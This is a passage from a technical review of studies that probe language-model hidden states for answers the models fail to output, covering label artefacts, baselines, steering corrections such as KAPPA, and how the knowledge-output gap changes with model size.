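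Part of the problem was the labels, which were assigned by keyword matching. This method counts an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the true conclusion, so longer answers are more likely to pass. A probe that detects length can therefore predict the label without any information about logic. Tests on new forms of argument did not reveal this artefact, because length also predicted the labels there. Under the strict, careful labels, the share of conclusions counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

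Probes did no better when applied before the model had started to write. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new forms of argument better than any probe did. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment cannot show that the hidden states contain anything more. Their models were also small and often wrote incomplete answers, so wording may be less informative about a short factual answer such as a company's name.

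Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not wording. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, before either answer had stated its result. A classifier that only weighted the words in the same stretch of text did so in 75%. In a larger set of pairs, the correct answer usually took longer to state its result, so the probe may have detected little more than how far along the answer was.

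### Retrieval and truth

A probe may also detect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, even if that leads to the wrong answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect this kind of retrieval. They distinguish two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

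To sort real errors into these kinds, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model gives its answer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the subject. Otherwise it counted as unassociated. Out of 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. These are the AUCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers:

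| Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Probes trained on a mixture of errors can therefore appear accurate mainly because most errors are unassociated. Associated errors make up only 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. Associated errors were also harder to prevent. After training to refuse questions on which it would make an unassociated error, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% after the same training for associated errors.

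Probes may detect something besides retrieval. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so the definition itself removes one difference between these errors and correct answers. The best probe still had an AUC of 0.69 on these errors, while output probability did no better than chance. The hidden states therefore held some information that distinguished some correct answers from associated errors, but not reliably.

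Other work confirms that hidden states clearly indicate familiarity. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe read Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at the end of a question and separated questions the model could answer from ones it always got wrong, with an AUC of 0.953. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and subject popularity alone at most 0.60, so the probe was not relying on either. The test left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, which would have been harder to classify.

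Beating a baseline at predicting correctness is much harder when the baseline includes the type of question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on three categories of question, which they answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. Probes on hidden states beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points overall but did 2.5 points worse than it on obscure subjects. The paper suggests that hidden states must reflect whether a model will refuse, because the model itself determines that, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

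### One model's hidden states against another's

If a probe detects only how hard or familiar a question is, any capable model's hidden states should work about as well as those of the model that answers. *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) tests this using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which answered three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of each question to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used those of another model given the same question.

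Over all questions, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict whether it would answer correctly better than another model's hidden states did. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so if Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma will answer correctly, they also predict that Llama will. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

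On these questions, the model's own hidden states predicted its success better than other models' hidden states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage appeared at around layers 10 to 15 and persisted in later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. There was no advantage on the mathematical problems, and on one of the two sets the other models' hidden states usually did better. The difficulty of a mathematical problem seems to depend on its structure, which any of the models can represent.

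The factual advantage is small. When the analysis included the larger Qwen3 32B, Gemma's own hidden states gave an AUC on trivia 0.034 higher than the best alternative, averaged over layers. The paper also reports this difference as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which implies AUCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's hidden states and 0.50 for the best alternative. At the best layer, the same calculation gives about 0.56 and 0.48.

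An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the choice of questions put the other model at a disadvantage. When two models disagree, any sign that the other model knows the answer is also a sign that Gemma does not, but the probe had learned to treat it as a sign that Gemma does. This may explain part of Gemma's lead. Such a sign would still be specific to the model that produced it, so the result still supports the existence of private information. Qwen3 32B also had a small but significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

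Much of the information the probes used was available from the words of the question, and so was not private to the model. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual questions. The private part helps predict whether a model will succeed, but it does not show that the model holds the right answer when it gives a wrong one, so it is not hidden knowledge in the sense of *Inside-Out*.

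### Ranking answers to the same question

Uncertainty and unfamiliar subjects cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure K compares only answers to the same question. A strong association between the question and an answer could still raise that answer's score. The Volvo example counts against this explanation, though it is only one example. The model associated the B58 most strongly with BMW, but the probe scored "BMW" lower than every other answer except "Stellantis". The best test would be to compute K using only wrong answers that are as closely associated with the subject as the right one, as in Cheang and colleagues' study.

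Testing a probe on new facts rules out the possibility that it learned those facts from its labels, such as who wrote a book that appears only in the test set. The probe can still learn what correct answers tend to have in common, such as being more specific than wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills, which is consistent with probes reading either the model's knowledge or these common features.

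Giving a probe only part of the input can show how much it relies on such patterns. In their test of judging conclusions, Villuri and colleagues replaced each argument's premises with those of another argument. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.828, so some of its success depended on the right premises, but most did not. A separate model built to represent the meaning of text reached only 0.642, and the first few layers of Qwen3-0.6B reached at most 0.60. This suggests that the probed model computed the signal rather than simply passing it on from the words.

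### What a sound probe study needs

No single comparison can rule out every alternative, so a convincing study needs several:

- **Labels that do not depend on wording.** Exact labels are best. Otherwise, researchers should check a sample of labels by hand, as Gekhman and colleagues did.
- **A control probe.** *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows a method that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. It trains an identical probe on altered labels and subtracts its AUC from that of the real one. In one version, the researchers shuffle the labels among hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so the control can learn only how often each position leads to success.
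- **Baselines without hidden states.** These include the question alone, the answer alone, and simple measures of difficulty, length and popularity.
- **Trained output scores.** The fairest test is how much hidden states add to a classifier that already uses the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), they raised the AUC by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline was already close to perfect.
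- **Comparisons within each question**, ideally with wrong answers that are as plausible and as familiar as the right one.
- **New kinds of question in the test set.** Researchers should also choose the probe's layer without using the test data. Villuri and colleagues did both.
- **Another model's hidden states**, if the claim is that a model knows something about itself.
- **Cases where truth and its usual signs come apart**, such as common misconceptions and role-play.
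- **A way to say "neither".** A probe with two classes has to call every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes.

*Inside-Out* and Villuri and colleagues' logic test each meet several of these requirements, but not all. Even a study that met them all would show only that hidden states contain information about the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann call such information a belief only if the model also uses it and it could be wrong. To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes too.

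## Whether a model can be made to act on what the probe reads

If a model's hidden states contain the right answer but its output is wrong, copying the probe's reading into the part of the hidden state that determines the output should correct the error. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) did this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* and closed most of the knowledge-output gap in one model, but only a quarter of it in another. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed hidden states in other ways on a medical task, and their best method corrected 24% of the errors. Neither result settles whether the models knew the answers, because researchers can force a model to give an answer that no probe finds in its hidden states, and an intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

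### Two readings of one hidden state

Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ended just before the option's symbol, as in "The correct answer is (". At each layer, they trained two linear probes on the hidden state at that point. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Prediction probes were often more than 90% accurate.

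The researchers tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that gave the most even spread of answers across the options. This removes much of any fixed preference for one option, so a badly placed threshold probably explains little of the remaining gap.

The gap depended on the kind of question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the knowledge probe's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than either model's. On reasoning and arithmetic, its lead was 2.5 to 5.5 points. On four of the five benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, the probe and the model were within one point of each other.

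This near-zero gap is consistent with the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Their probe scored one proposed answer at a time, whereas the probe here has to identify the position of the correct option in a list. The hidden state can contain that position only if the model has already compared the options, and by then the output may reflect the comparison too.

A probe for four options has four sets of weights, each a direction in the space of hidden states, and together they span a subspace. Park and colleagues measured the average angle between the knowledge subspace and the prediction subspace, which is 0° if they are identical and 90° if they are perpendicular. The angle was about 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the later ones, close to the 88.7° for random subspaces. For Llama, benchmarks with a larger angle also had a larger gap, with a rank correlation of 0.98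 across eight benchmarks. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.62 and not statistically significant.

Some correlation is expected, because two linear probes that give the same answers from the same hidden states tend to have similar weights. The two readings can also be related when the angle between them is large, because the numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together, which lets probes with very different weights agree. The two subspaces scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on a measure of how similarly they arrange the questions, where 1 means identically. Random subspaces scored at most about 0.2.

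### The smallest change that moves the answer

Park and colleagues call their correction KAPPA. It starts from the two readings of a hidden state h, each with one score per option:

k = Wₖᵀh + bₖ (knowledge)

p = Wₚᵀh + bₚ (prediction)

The columns of Wₖ and Wₚ are the probes' weights for each option. KAPPA looks for the smallest change d that makes the new prediction reading equal to the old knowledge reading:

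Wₚᵀ(h + d) + bₚ = k, or more simply, Wₚᵀd = k − p

Any part of d at right angles to the prediction subspace would make d longer without changing the prediction reading. The shortest d therefore lies inside that subspace, so d = Wₚc for some list of numbers c. Substituting this gives WₚᵀWₚc = k − p, and therefore

d = Wₚ(WₚᵀWₚ)⁻¹(k − p)

If each probe gives only one score, this becomes d = wₚ(k − p) / |wₚ|².

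Suppose a question has two options, and a positive reading means A while a negative one means B. The hidden state is (1, 3), the prediction weights are (2, 0), the knowledge weights are (0, −1) and both constants are zero. The prediction reading p is 2, so the model will choose A. The knowledge reading k is −3, which indicates B. Since k − p is −5 and |wₚ|² is 4, d = (2, 0) × (−5/4) = (−2.5, 0). Adding d to the hidden state gives (−1.5, 3). The prediction reading is now −3, so the model should choose B. The knowledge reading is still −3 because the second number in the hidden state has not changed.

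The version the researchers tested multiplies the knowledge reading by 30 when it changes one layer, or by 10 when it changes several. In the example, a factor of 30 moves the target from −3 to −90 and the first number of the hidden state from 1 to −45. This is still the smallest change that reaches the target, but the target is far more extreme than the knowledge probe's reading.

### How many answers it corrected

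These are the results on TruthfulQA:

| Percentage correct | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| Same vector added for every question | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| KAPPA, one layer | 67.8 | 60.6 |
| KAPPA, six layers | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Knowledge probe | 76.3 | 80.1 |

With six layers, KAPPA closed 86% of the gap for Llama but only 25% for Qwen. On Qwen, the one-layer version did slightly worse than an older method that adds the same vector for every question. Increasing the factor from 30 to 80 raised the one-layer results to 70.3% and 64.2%, so part of the shortfall may be because the intervention was too weak. On the knowledge benchmarks there was little to correct, and accuracy mostly changed by less than two points.

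Probes trained on one dataset usually worked poorly on another. Most of the exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, as Orgad and colleagues also found for probes of truth.

KAPPA also had little effect when Qwen answered without a list of options. Changing one layer raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowered it on arithmetic problems from 91.6% to 90.7%. The arithmetic results show that a hidden state may hold little before a model starts to write. When Qwen had to pick an option at once, it was right 47.8% of the time and the knowledge probe was right 50.3% of the time. When Qwen could answer freely, presumably with its working, it was right more than 90% of the time.

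### Whether the model had the answer

Every time KAPPA corrects the model, it uses the weights of the knowledge probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples. Its results therefore show that a model combined with a trained probe does better than the model alone. Like any probe trained on labels, this one may combine information in ways the model does not, or rely on a feature that correct answers in TruthfulQA share, such as denying a popular belief.

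KAPPA follows the probe even when the model's own answers are more accurate. On multiple-choice arithmetic questions, Qwen3 14B was right 63.5% of the time and its knowledge probe was right 56.6% of the time. One-layer KAPPA reduced the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

Park and colleagues conclude that KAPPA changes an abstract representation of the model's choice, which later layers turn into an answer symbol. To test whether the correction simply raises the score of whichever symbol the probe prefers, they compared the prediction subspace with the weights the model uses to score the symbols. At the layers they changed, the average angle between the two was 65° to 70°, so KAPPA does not act mainly on those scores. Probes trained on questions with options 1 to 4 also helped on a benchmark with options A to C.

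That conclusion is plausible, but a step at 65° to 70° still has more than a third of its length along the scoring directions, so a strong push could also raise a symbol's score directly. More importantly, where the correction enters the model doesn't show where the answer came from, because a classifier could supply an answer through an abstract representation just as well as through the final scores.

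### Answers that appear only in the prompt

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used a task in which each prompt randomly pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds some meaningless text, and asks which action word belongs to one of the nouns. Because the pairs change with every prompt, the probe could not have learned the answers from its labels. The probe reads only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so the model must have brought the information there. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer changed to match the new noun more often than chance in 15 of 16 models.

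On prompts that the models got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. The researchers then ran a version with six pairs, in which they added a vector pointing from the typical hidden state for the model's word to the typical one for the probe's word. If the two words were the same, they changed nothing.

Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. It rose from 32% to 75% for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, but only from 25% to 29% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Random vectors of the same length corrected between 2% and 18% of the errors, so the vector's direction mattered.

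This is better evidence than KAPPA's results on TruthfulQA, because no general feature of right answers could help here. In another test, Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the probe's word into the prompt, which raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average across six models. It is easy to improve a model by telling it the answer, so the gain shows that the probe's word was often right but does not explain why the model did not give it unaided.

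A follow-up by two of the same researchers shows that steering can also impose an answer that a probe does not find. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, steered Pythia-1.4B at several points in its training. They pushed it towards the right word, towards the probe's word, or in a random direction:

| Training step | Errors | Corrected with the right word | Corrected with the probe's word | Corrected at random |
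|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

The first two interventions are identical whenever the probe reads the right word, so the difference of 183 corrections at step 8,000 must come from errors on which the probe read a wrong word. In at least 183 of 298 cases, steering made the model give the right answer even though the probe had not found it in the hidden state.

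In the follow-up, Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether the output had lost the information. They trained one classifier on the last hidden state and another on the model's scores for the candidate words. On the fully trained model's errors, they could not detect any advantage for the hidden state, though with 193 errors and few training examples per word, the test could have missed a modest one. The result leaves open the possibility that the scores still contain information about the right answer that is lost when the highest-scoring word is chosen.

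### Missed hazards in messages about patients

Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 messages about patients, of which 144 described a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model wrote free-form advice, and a program searched it for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" to decide whether the model had reported a hazard. By this count, the model reported 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.982, which the paper gives as 98.2%.

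The researchers report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUC and the model's detection rate. But an AUC measures ranking, while the detection rate covers only hazardous messages and depends on how readily the model labels messages hazardous. A model that called every message hazardous would detect 100% of hazards and have an AUC of 0.5. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The model classified 281 of the 400 messages correctly, or 70%, and the probe classified 96% correctly, a gap of 26 points.

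Some of that gap comes from the phrases the program searched for. The model often recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which the program did not count. With a refined list of phrases, the detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The probe's result also needs caution because the probes may have relied heavily on vocabulary and style. A doctor wrote half of the messages for the study, and that half contained 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real messages, nearly all harmless. A classifier that called every invented message hazardous and every real one harmless would be right 80% of the time, with an AUC of 0.83. A probe on the first layer, where the model had not yet done much processing, already had an AUC of 0.96.

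Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention to correct the missed hazards:

- **Concepts.** They used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts that people can turn up or down. They changed the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard.
- **Features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and they set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards that Qwen had reported.
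- **Patching at layer 22.** They added a vector pointing from the average hidden state for missed hazards to the average for reported ones.
- **Steering at layer 23.** They did the same at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Reported hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
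| Hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. More than 99.9% of the concept levels in Steerling were already close to zero, so the concepts probably had little influence on its answers. Steering at strength 10 had the best result, correcting 15 more hazards than it lost. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength, but at strength 5, steering had a net gain of 10 hazards and a random vector had a net loss of 6.

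These counts leave out the harmless messages, so a vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often in general would look successful even if it caused more false alarms.

None of the four interventions tests quite what KAPPA tests. The vectors came from the difference between reported and missed hazards, while the probe had learned the difference between hazardous and harmless messages. At layer 23, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Several reasonable interventions corrected few errors, but the study didn't test copying the probe's reading into the direction that controls Qwen's advice.

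### Why corrections fail

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report an even clearer failure. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and steered each model along the direction that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They tried six strengths per model, and no wrong answer became right. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that changing one layer at one position may be the wrong kind of intervention.

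A simpler problem is that a sign of error does not identify the right answer. KAPPA and the steering in *Legible Failures* push the model towards a particular option or word, which may be why they did better.

The same problem could explain two failures in longer reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe separated correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUC of 0.787. Removing the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and stronger steering lowered it by 6 points in one model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) covers medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others only a little better than always guessing the more common kind. None of the 29 ways of steering produced a meaningful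 gain.

Steering can also fail even when the target is known. The questions in *Causal Tongue-Tie* have only two possible answers, so a probe that identifies the right one also shows which way to push the model. The probe reads a stable direction, but that direction can't be used to switch the model's answer. The model may compute its answer from a different direction. KAPPA allows for this by reading from one subspace and writing to another.

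Later layers can also undo a change. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), changes made too early seemed to disappear, and the original prediction came back. Basu and colleagues suggest that something similar happened when they changed their hazard features, which had no effect.

An intervention can also have no effect at all because the method itself failed. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, set a check for their steering method in advance. The method failed the check, so they do not treat their negative result as evidence. Liu successfully used the same code to steer whether a model refuses requests. The best control is to steer towards the known right answer. In *Legible Failures*, this corrected only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's errors, so steering towards the probe's word had little chance of working in that model,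 whatever its hidden states contained.

### What each result proves

A failed correction shows only that one particular change does not fix the answer, and only if a control confirms that the method works. The probe's reading may still be useful. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, every attempt to make the model generate better answers failed, but using the probe to withhold the least promising 30% of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points.

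A successful correction shows that the changed part of the hidden state can control the answer. If the target came from a probe rather than the answer key, it also shows that a trained classifier can find the right answer in the hidden states often enough to help. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rotating one hidden state per question led models to the right answer more often than their own written reasoning did. But finding each rotation required the answer key, because the researchers first sorted hidden states from that reasoning by whether transplanting them produced the right answer.

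Neither kind of result shows whether the model normally uses what the probe reads. Removing that information tests this more directly. When Liu erased the direction linked to errors after long reasoning, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Llama therefore seems to use something along that direction, although pushing along it did not correct any errors. According to Liu, the direction overlaps heavily with computation the model needs for the task, so erasing it damages more than the signal the probe detects.

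## Whether the gap narrows or widens as models grow

If models answer wrongly because they are too small to use everything in their hidden states, the knowledge-output gap should shrink as they grow. It usually does when measured in percentage points. However, a model that is nearly always right has little room for a gap, and measures that adjust for this often show much less change. In one family of models, the number of facts that a model has stored but cannot recall grows with model size.

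### Points, errors and odds

Park and colleagues ran their multiple-choice test on three sizes of Qwen3. These are the results on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions:

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 56.5% | 71.6% | 79.5% |
| Probe correct | 78.7% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| Gap as a share of the model's errors | 51% | 50% | 47% |
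| Probe's odds divided by the model's odds | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Probe and model agree | 60.0% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The gap falls by more than half, from 22.2 percentage points for the 4B model to 9.6 for the 32B model. But the 32B model also makes fewer errors that a probe could avoid, since it is wrong on only 20.5% of the questions, compared with 43.5% for the 4B model. As a share of the model's error rate, the gap is 51% for the 4B model and 47% for the 32B model. At every size, the probe makes about half as many errors as the model.

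Even the small fall from 51% to 47% may be noise. When Park and colleagues redrew the wrong options at random for two other models, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A change of that size either way in the 32B model's accuracy would put its share between 43% and 50%. Three other models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, also fit the pattern. Their own answers were right between 40.7% and 58.8% of the time, but the gap was always between 45% and 52% of their errors.

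The odds give a third answer. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, because it gives four right answers for every wrong one. The ratio of the probe's odds to the model's falls from 2.8 to 2.1, which is a modest narrowing. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, known as the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This use of "logit" is separate from its other meaning, the score a model gives a token. On this scale, the gap narrows from 1.05 for the 4B model to 0.87 for the 14B model and 0.75 for the 32B model.

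The best measure depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many more questions the probe answers correctly than the model. The share of errors is more useful for judging whether a wrong answer means the model lacks the information. The logit scale helps when one of the scores is close to 100%.

Disagreement between the probe and the model, which Park and colleagues use as one measure of the gap, can also be misleading. On arithmetic problems, the two agreed 70.4% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 63.5% for Qwen3 14B, so by this measure the gap grew. But the probe was 0.4 points less accurate than the smaller model and 6.9 points less accurate than the larger one, so the extra disagreement is not a sign of hidden knowledge.

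On TruthfulQA, the probe's accuracy rises by about 10 points between the 4B and 32B models, while the models' own accuracy rises by 23. Park and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may pass on knowledge that the small model cannot yet use. They add that distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are not distilled yet have gaps of 19.6 and 28.8 points.

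Alternatively, the probe may rely partly on a general feature of TruthfulQA's right answers, such as denying a popular belief. If small models represent that feature almost as well as large ones, the probe's accuracy will change little with size. The gap would then narrow because the models' answers improve, even if the models never had much hidden knowledge.

KAPPA, which copies the probe's reading into the part of the hidden state that determines the answer, also worked better in larger models. With a factor of 80 at one layer, it closed 22% of the gap in the 4B model, 27% in the 14B model and 47% in the 32B model. This suggests that the information the probe detects becomes easier to turn into an answer as models grow, but the evidence comes from one model family and one dataset.

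### Logical conclusions

Villuri and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 on their logic task:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy in free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

Nearly all the narrowing happens between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In the smallest model, valid and invalid conclusions were 75% as far apart along the direction that produces the margin as along the probe's direction, but in the 4B model the two distances were equal. The threshold also no longer caused many errors in the 4B model, because 46.5% of the margins were above zero, compared with all of them in the smallest model. This improvement does not depend on training the model to follow instructions,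 since the 4B model was right 91.4% of the time before that training.

At 8 billion parameters, the probe's remaining lead over the margin is too small to tell how much of the margin's shortfall the probe recovers. The margin's AUC is 0.020 below a perfect score, and the 95% confidence interval for the probe's lead runs from about zero to 0.019, so the probe might recover almost none of the shortfall or almost all of it.

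Accuracy in free replies fell between the 4B and 8B models because Villuri and colleagues counted replies containing neither YES nor NO as wrong, and 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 replies contained neither. The 8B model was right in 93.7% of its other replies. Its margins ranked the conclusions just as well, but anyone who compared the probe only with free replies would conclude that the gap had widened.

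The 4B model and its probe also disagreed more often than the small gap in their overall accuracy suggests. The model judged 82 conclusions wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63%). But the probe's overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, or about 22 conclusions, so it must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly.

The TruthfulQA shares of errors are also net figures. Given how often the probe and the model agreed there, the probe was right on 51% to 71% of the 4B model's errors and 47% to 67% of the 32B model's.

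The gap on rare facts in *LUMOS* also narrows with size.

### Recognising a name and producing it

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters on mythology. They took 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and recorded a name for each role in ten cultures. They then tested each model in three ways:

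- **Probe:** The model reads a sentence that gives a name and a role but no culture, such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god". A linear probe on the hidden states for the name chooses one of the ten cultures.
- **Selection:** The prompt gives the role and the culture, and the model chooses from ten names, one for each culture.
- **Generation:** The prompt gives the role and the culture, and the model has to produce the name.

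On average, the probe was right 79% of the time, selection 67% and generation 26%. These are the results for the smallest and largest models in five families:

| | Probe | Selection | Generation | Probe minus generation | Selection minus generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1.2B to 8B | 79% → 88% | 20% → 74% | 9% → 25% | 70 → 63 | 11 → 49 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 83% → 86% | 52% → 86% | 20% → 31% | 63 → 55 | 32 → 55 |
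| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 61% → 69% | 41% → 95% | 27% → 43% | 34 → 26 | 14 → 52 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 77% → 83% | 42% → 83% | 13% → 26% | 64 → 57 | 29 → 57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 75% → 80% | 40% → 67% | 12% → 24% | 63 → 56 | 28 → 43 |

The gap between probe and generation scores narrows as models grow in every family, but it never closes. The narrowing is uncertain for Gemma, because elsewhere the paper reports a generation score of 36% for the largest model and a gap of 33 points, which is almost the same as the smallest model's gap.

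The trend again depends on how the gap is measured. In the Llama models with 1.2, 3.2 and 8 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy between probe and generation falls from 70 to 65 to 63 percentage points. As a share of the generation error rate, the gap rises from 77% to 79% to 84%. The ratio of the probe's odds of being correct to those of generation falls from about 38 to 22 and then stays there.

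This gap does not measure how often a model holds a name and fails to produce it. The probe receives the name and only has to link it to a culture, while a model generating text starts from the culture and has to find the name. Similarly, a person may recognise Quetzalcoatl as an Aztec god but be unable to name one when asked. A name's spelling also helps identify its culture. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters was right 60% of the time, and the probe on the smallest Gemma was not significantly better.

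Selection is more comparable to the probe because guessing is right 10% of the time in both, and the gap between these two often disappears. Selection is as accurate as the probe in the largest Yi and Phi models, and more accurate in five models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families. The largest Gemma model chose the right name 95% of the time, 26 percentage points more often than its probe, so a probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on what a model knows.

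The gap between selection and generation widens in all five families. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in the gap between checking answers and producing them, as did *UQ*. However, some of the widening may come from the test. Small models can struggle with the multiple-choice format, and the smallest Llama's score of 20% is unreliable because the model seldom answered with a letter. Without that model, Llama's gap grows only from 42 to 49 points.

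Strict scoring may also lower the larger models' generation scores. The recorded name for the Norse sky god is Thor, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief sky god of Norse tradition is Odin. A model that answers "Odin" is therefore marked wrong, even if it knows Norse mythology well. Selection avoids this problem because the list contains only one Norse name.

### Spelling questions and ceiling effects

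Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found no single trend when they compared 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about spelling. A typical prompt asked for the last letter of "cat", after three solved examples. The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt and tested them on new words. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the three smallest and the three largest models, and its correlation with size across all 16:

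| Question | Three smallest | Three largest | Correlation, percentage points | Correlation, logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 42.4 | 1.3 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Word length | 23.7 | 3.9 | −0.63 | −0.65 |
| Most frequent letter | 13.5 | 7.6 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Letter at a given position | 2.9 | −0.4 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Number of times a given letter occurs | 10.5 | 10.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
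| Number of different letters | 13.9 | 14.8 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
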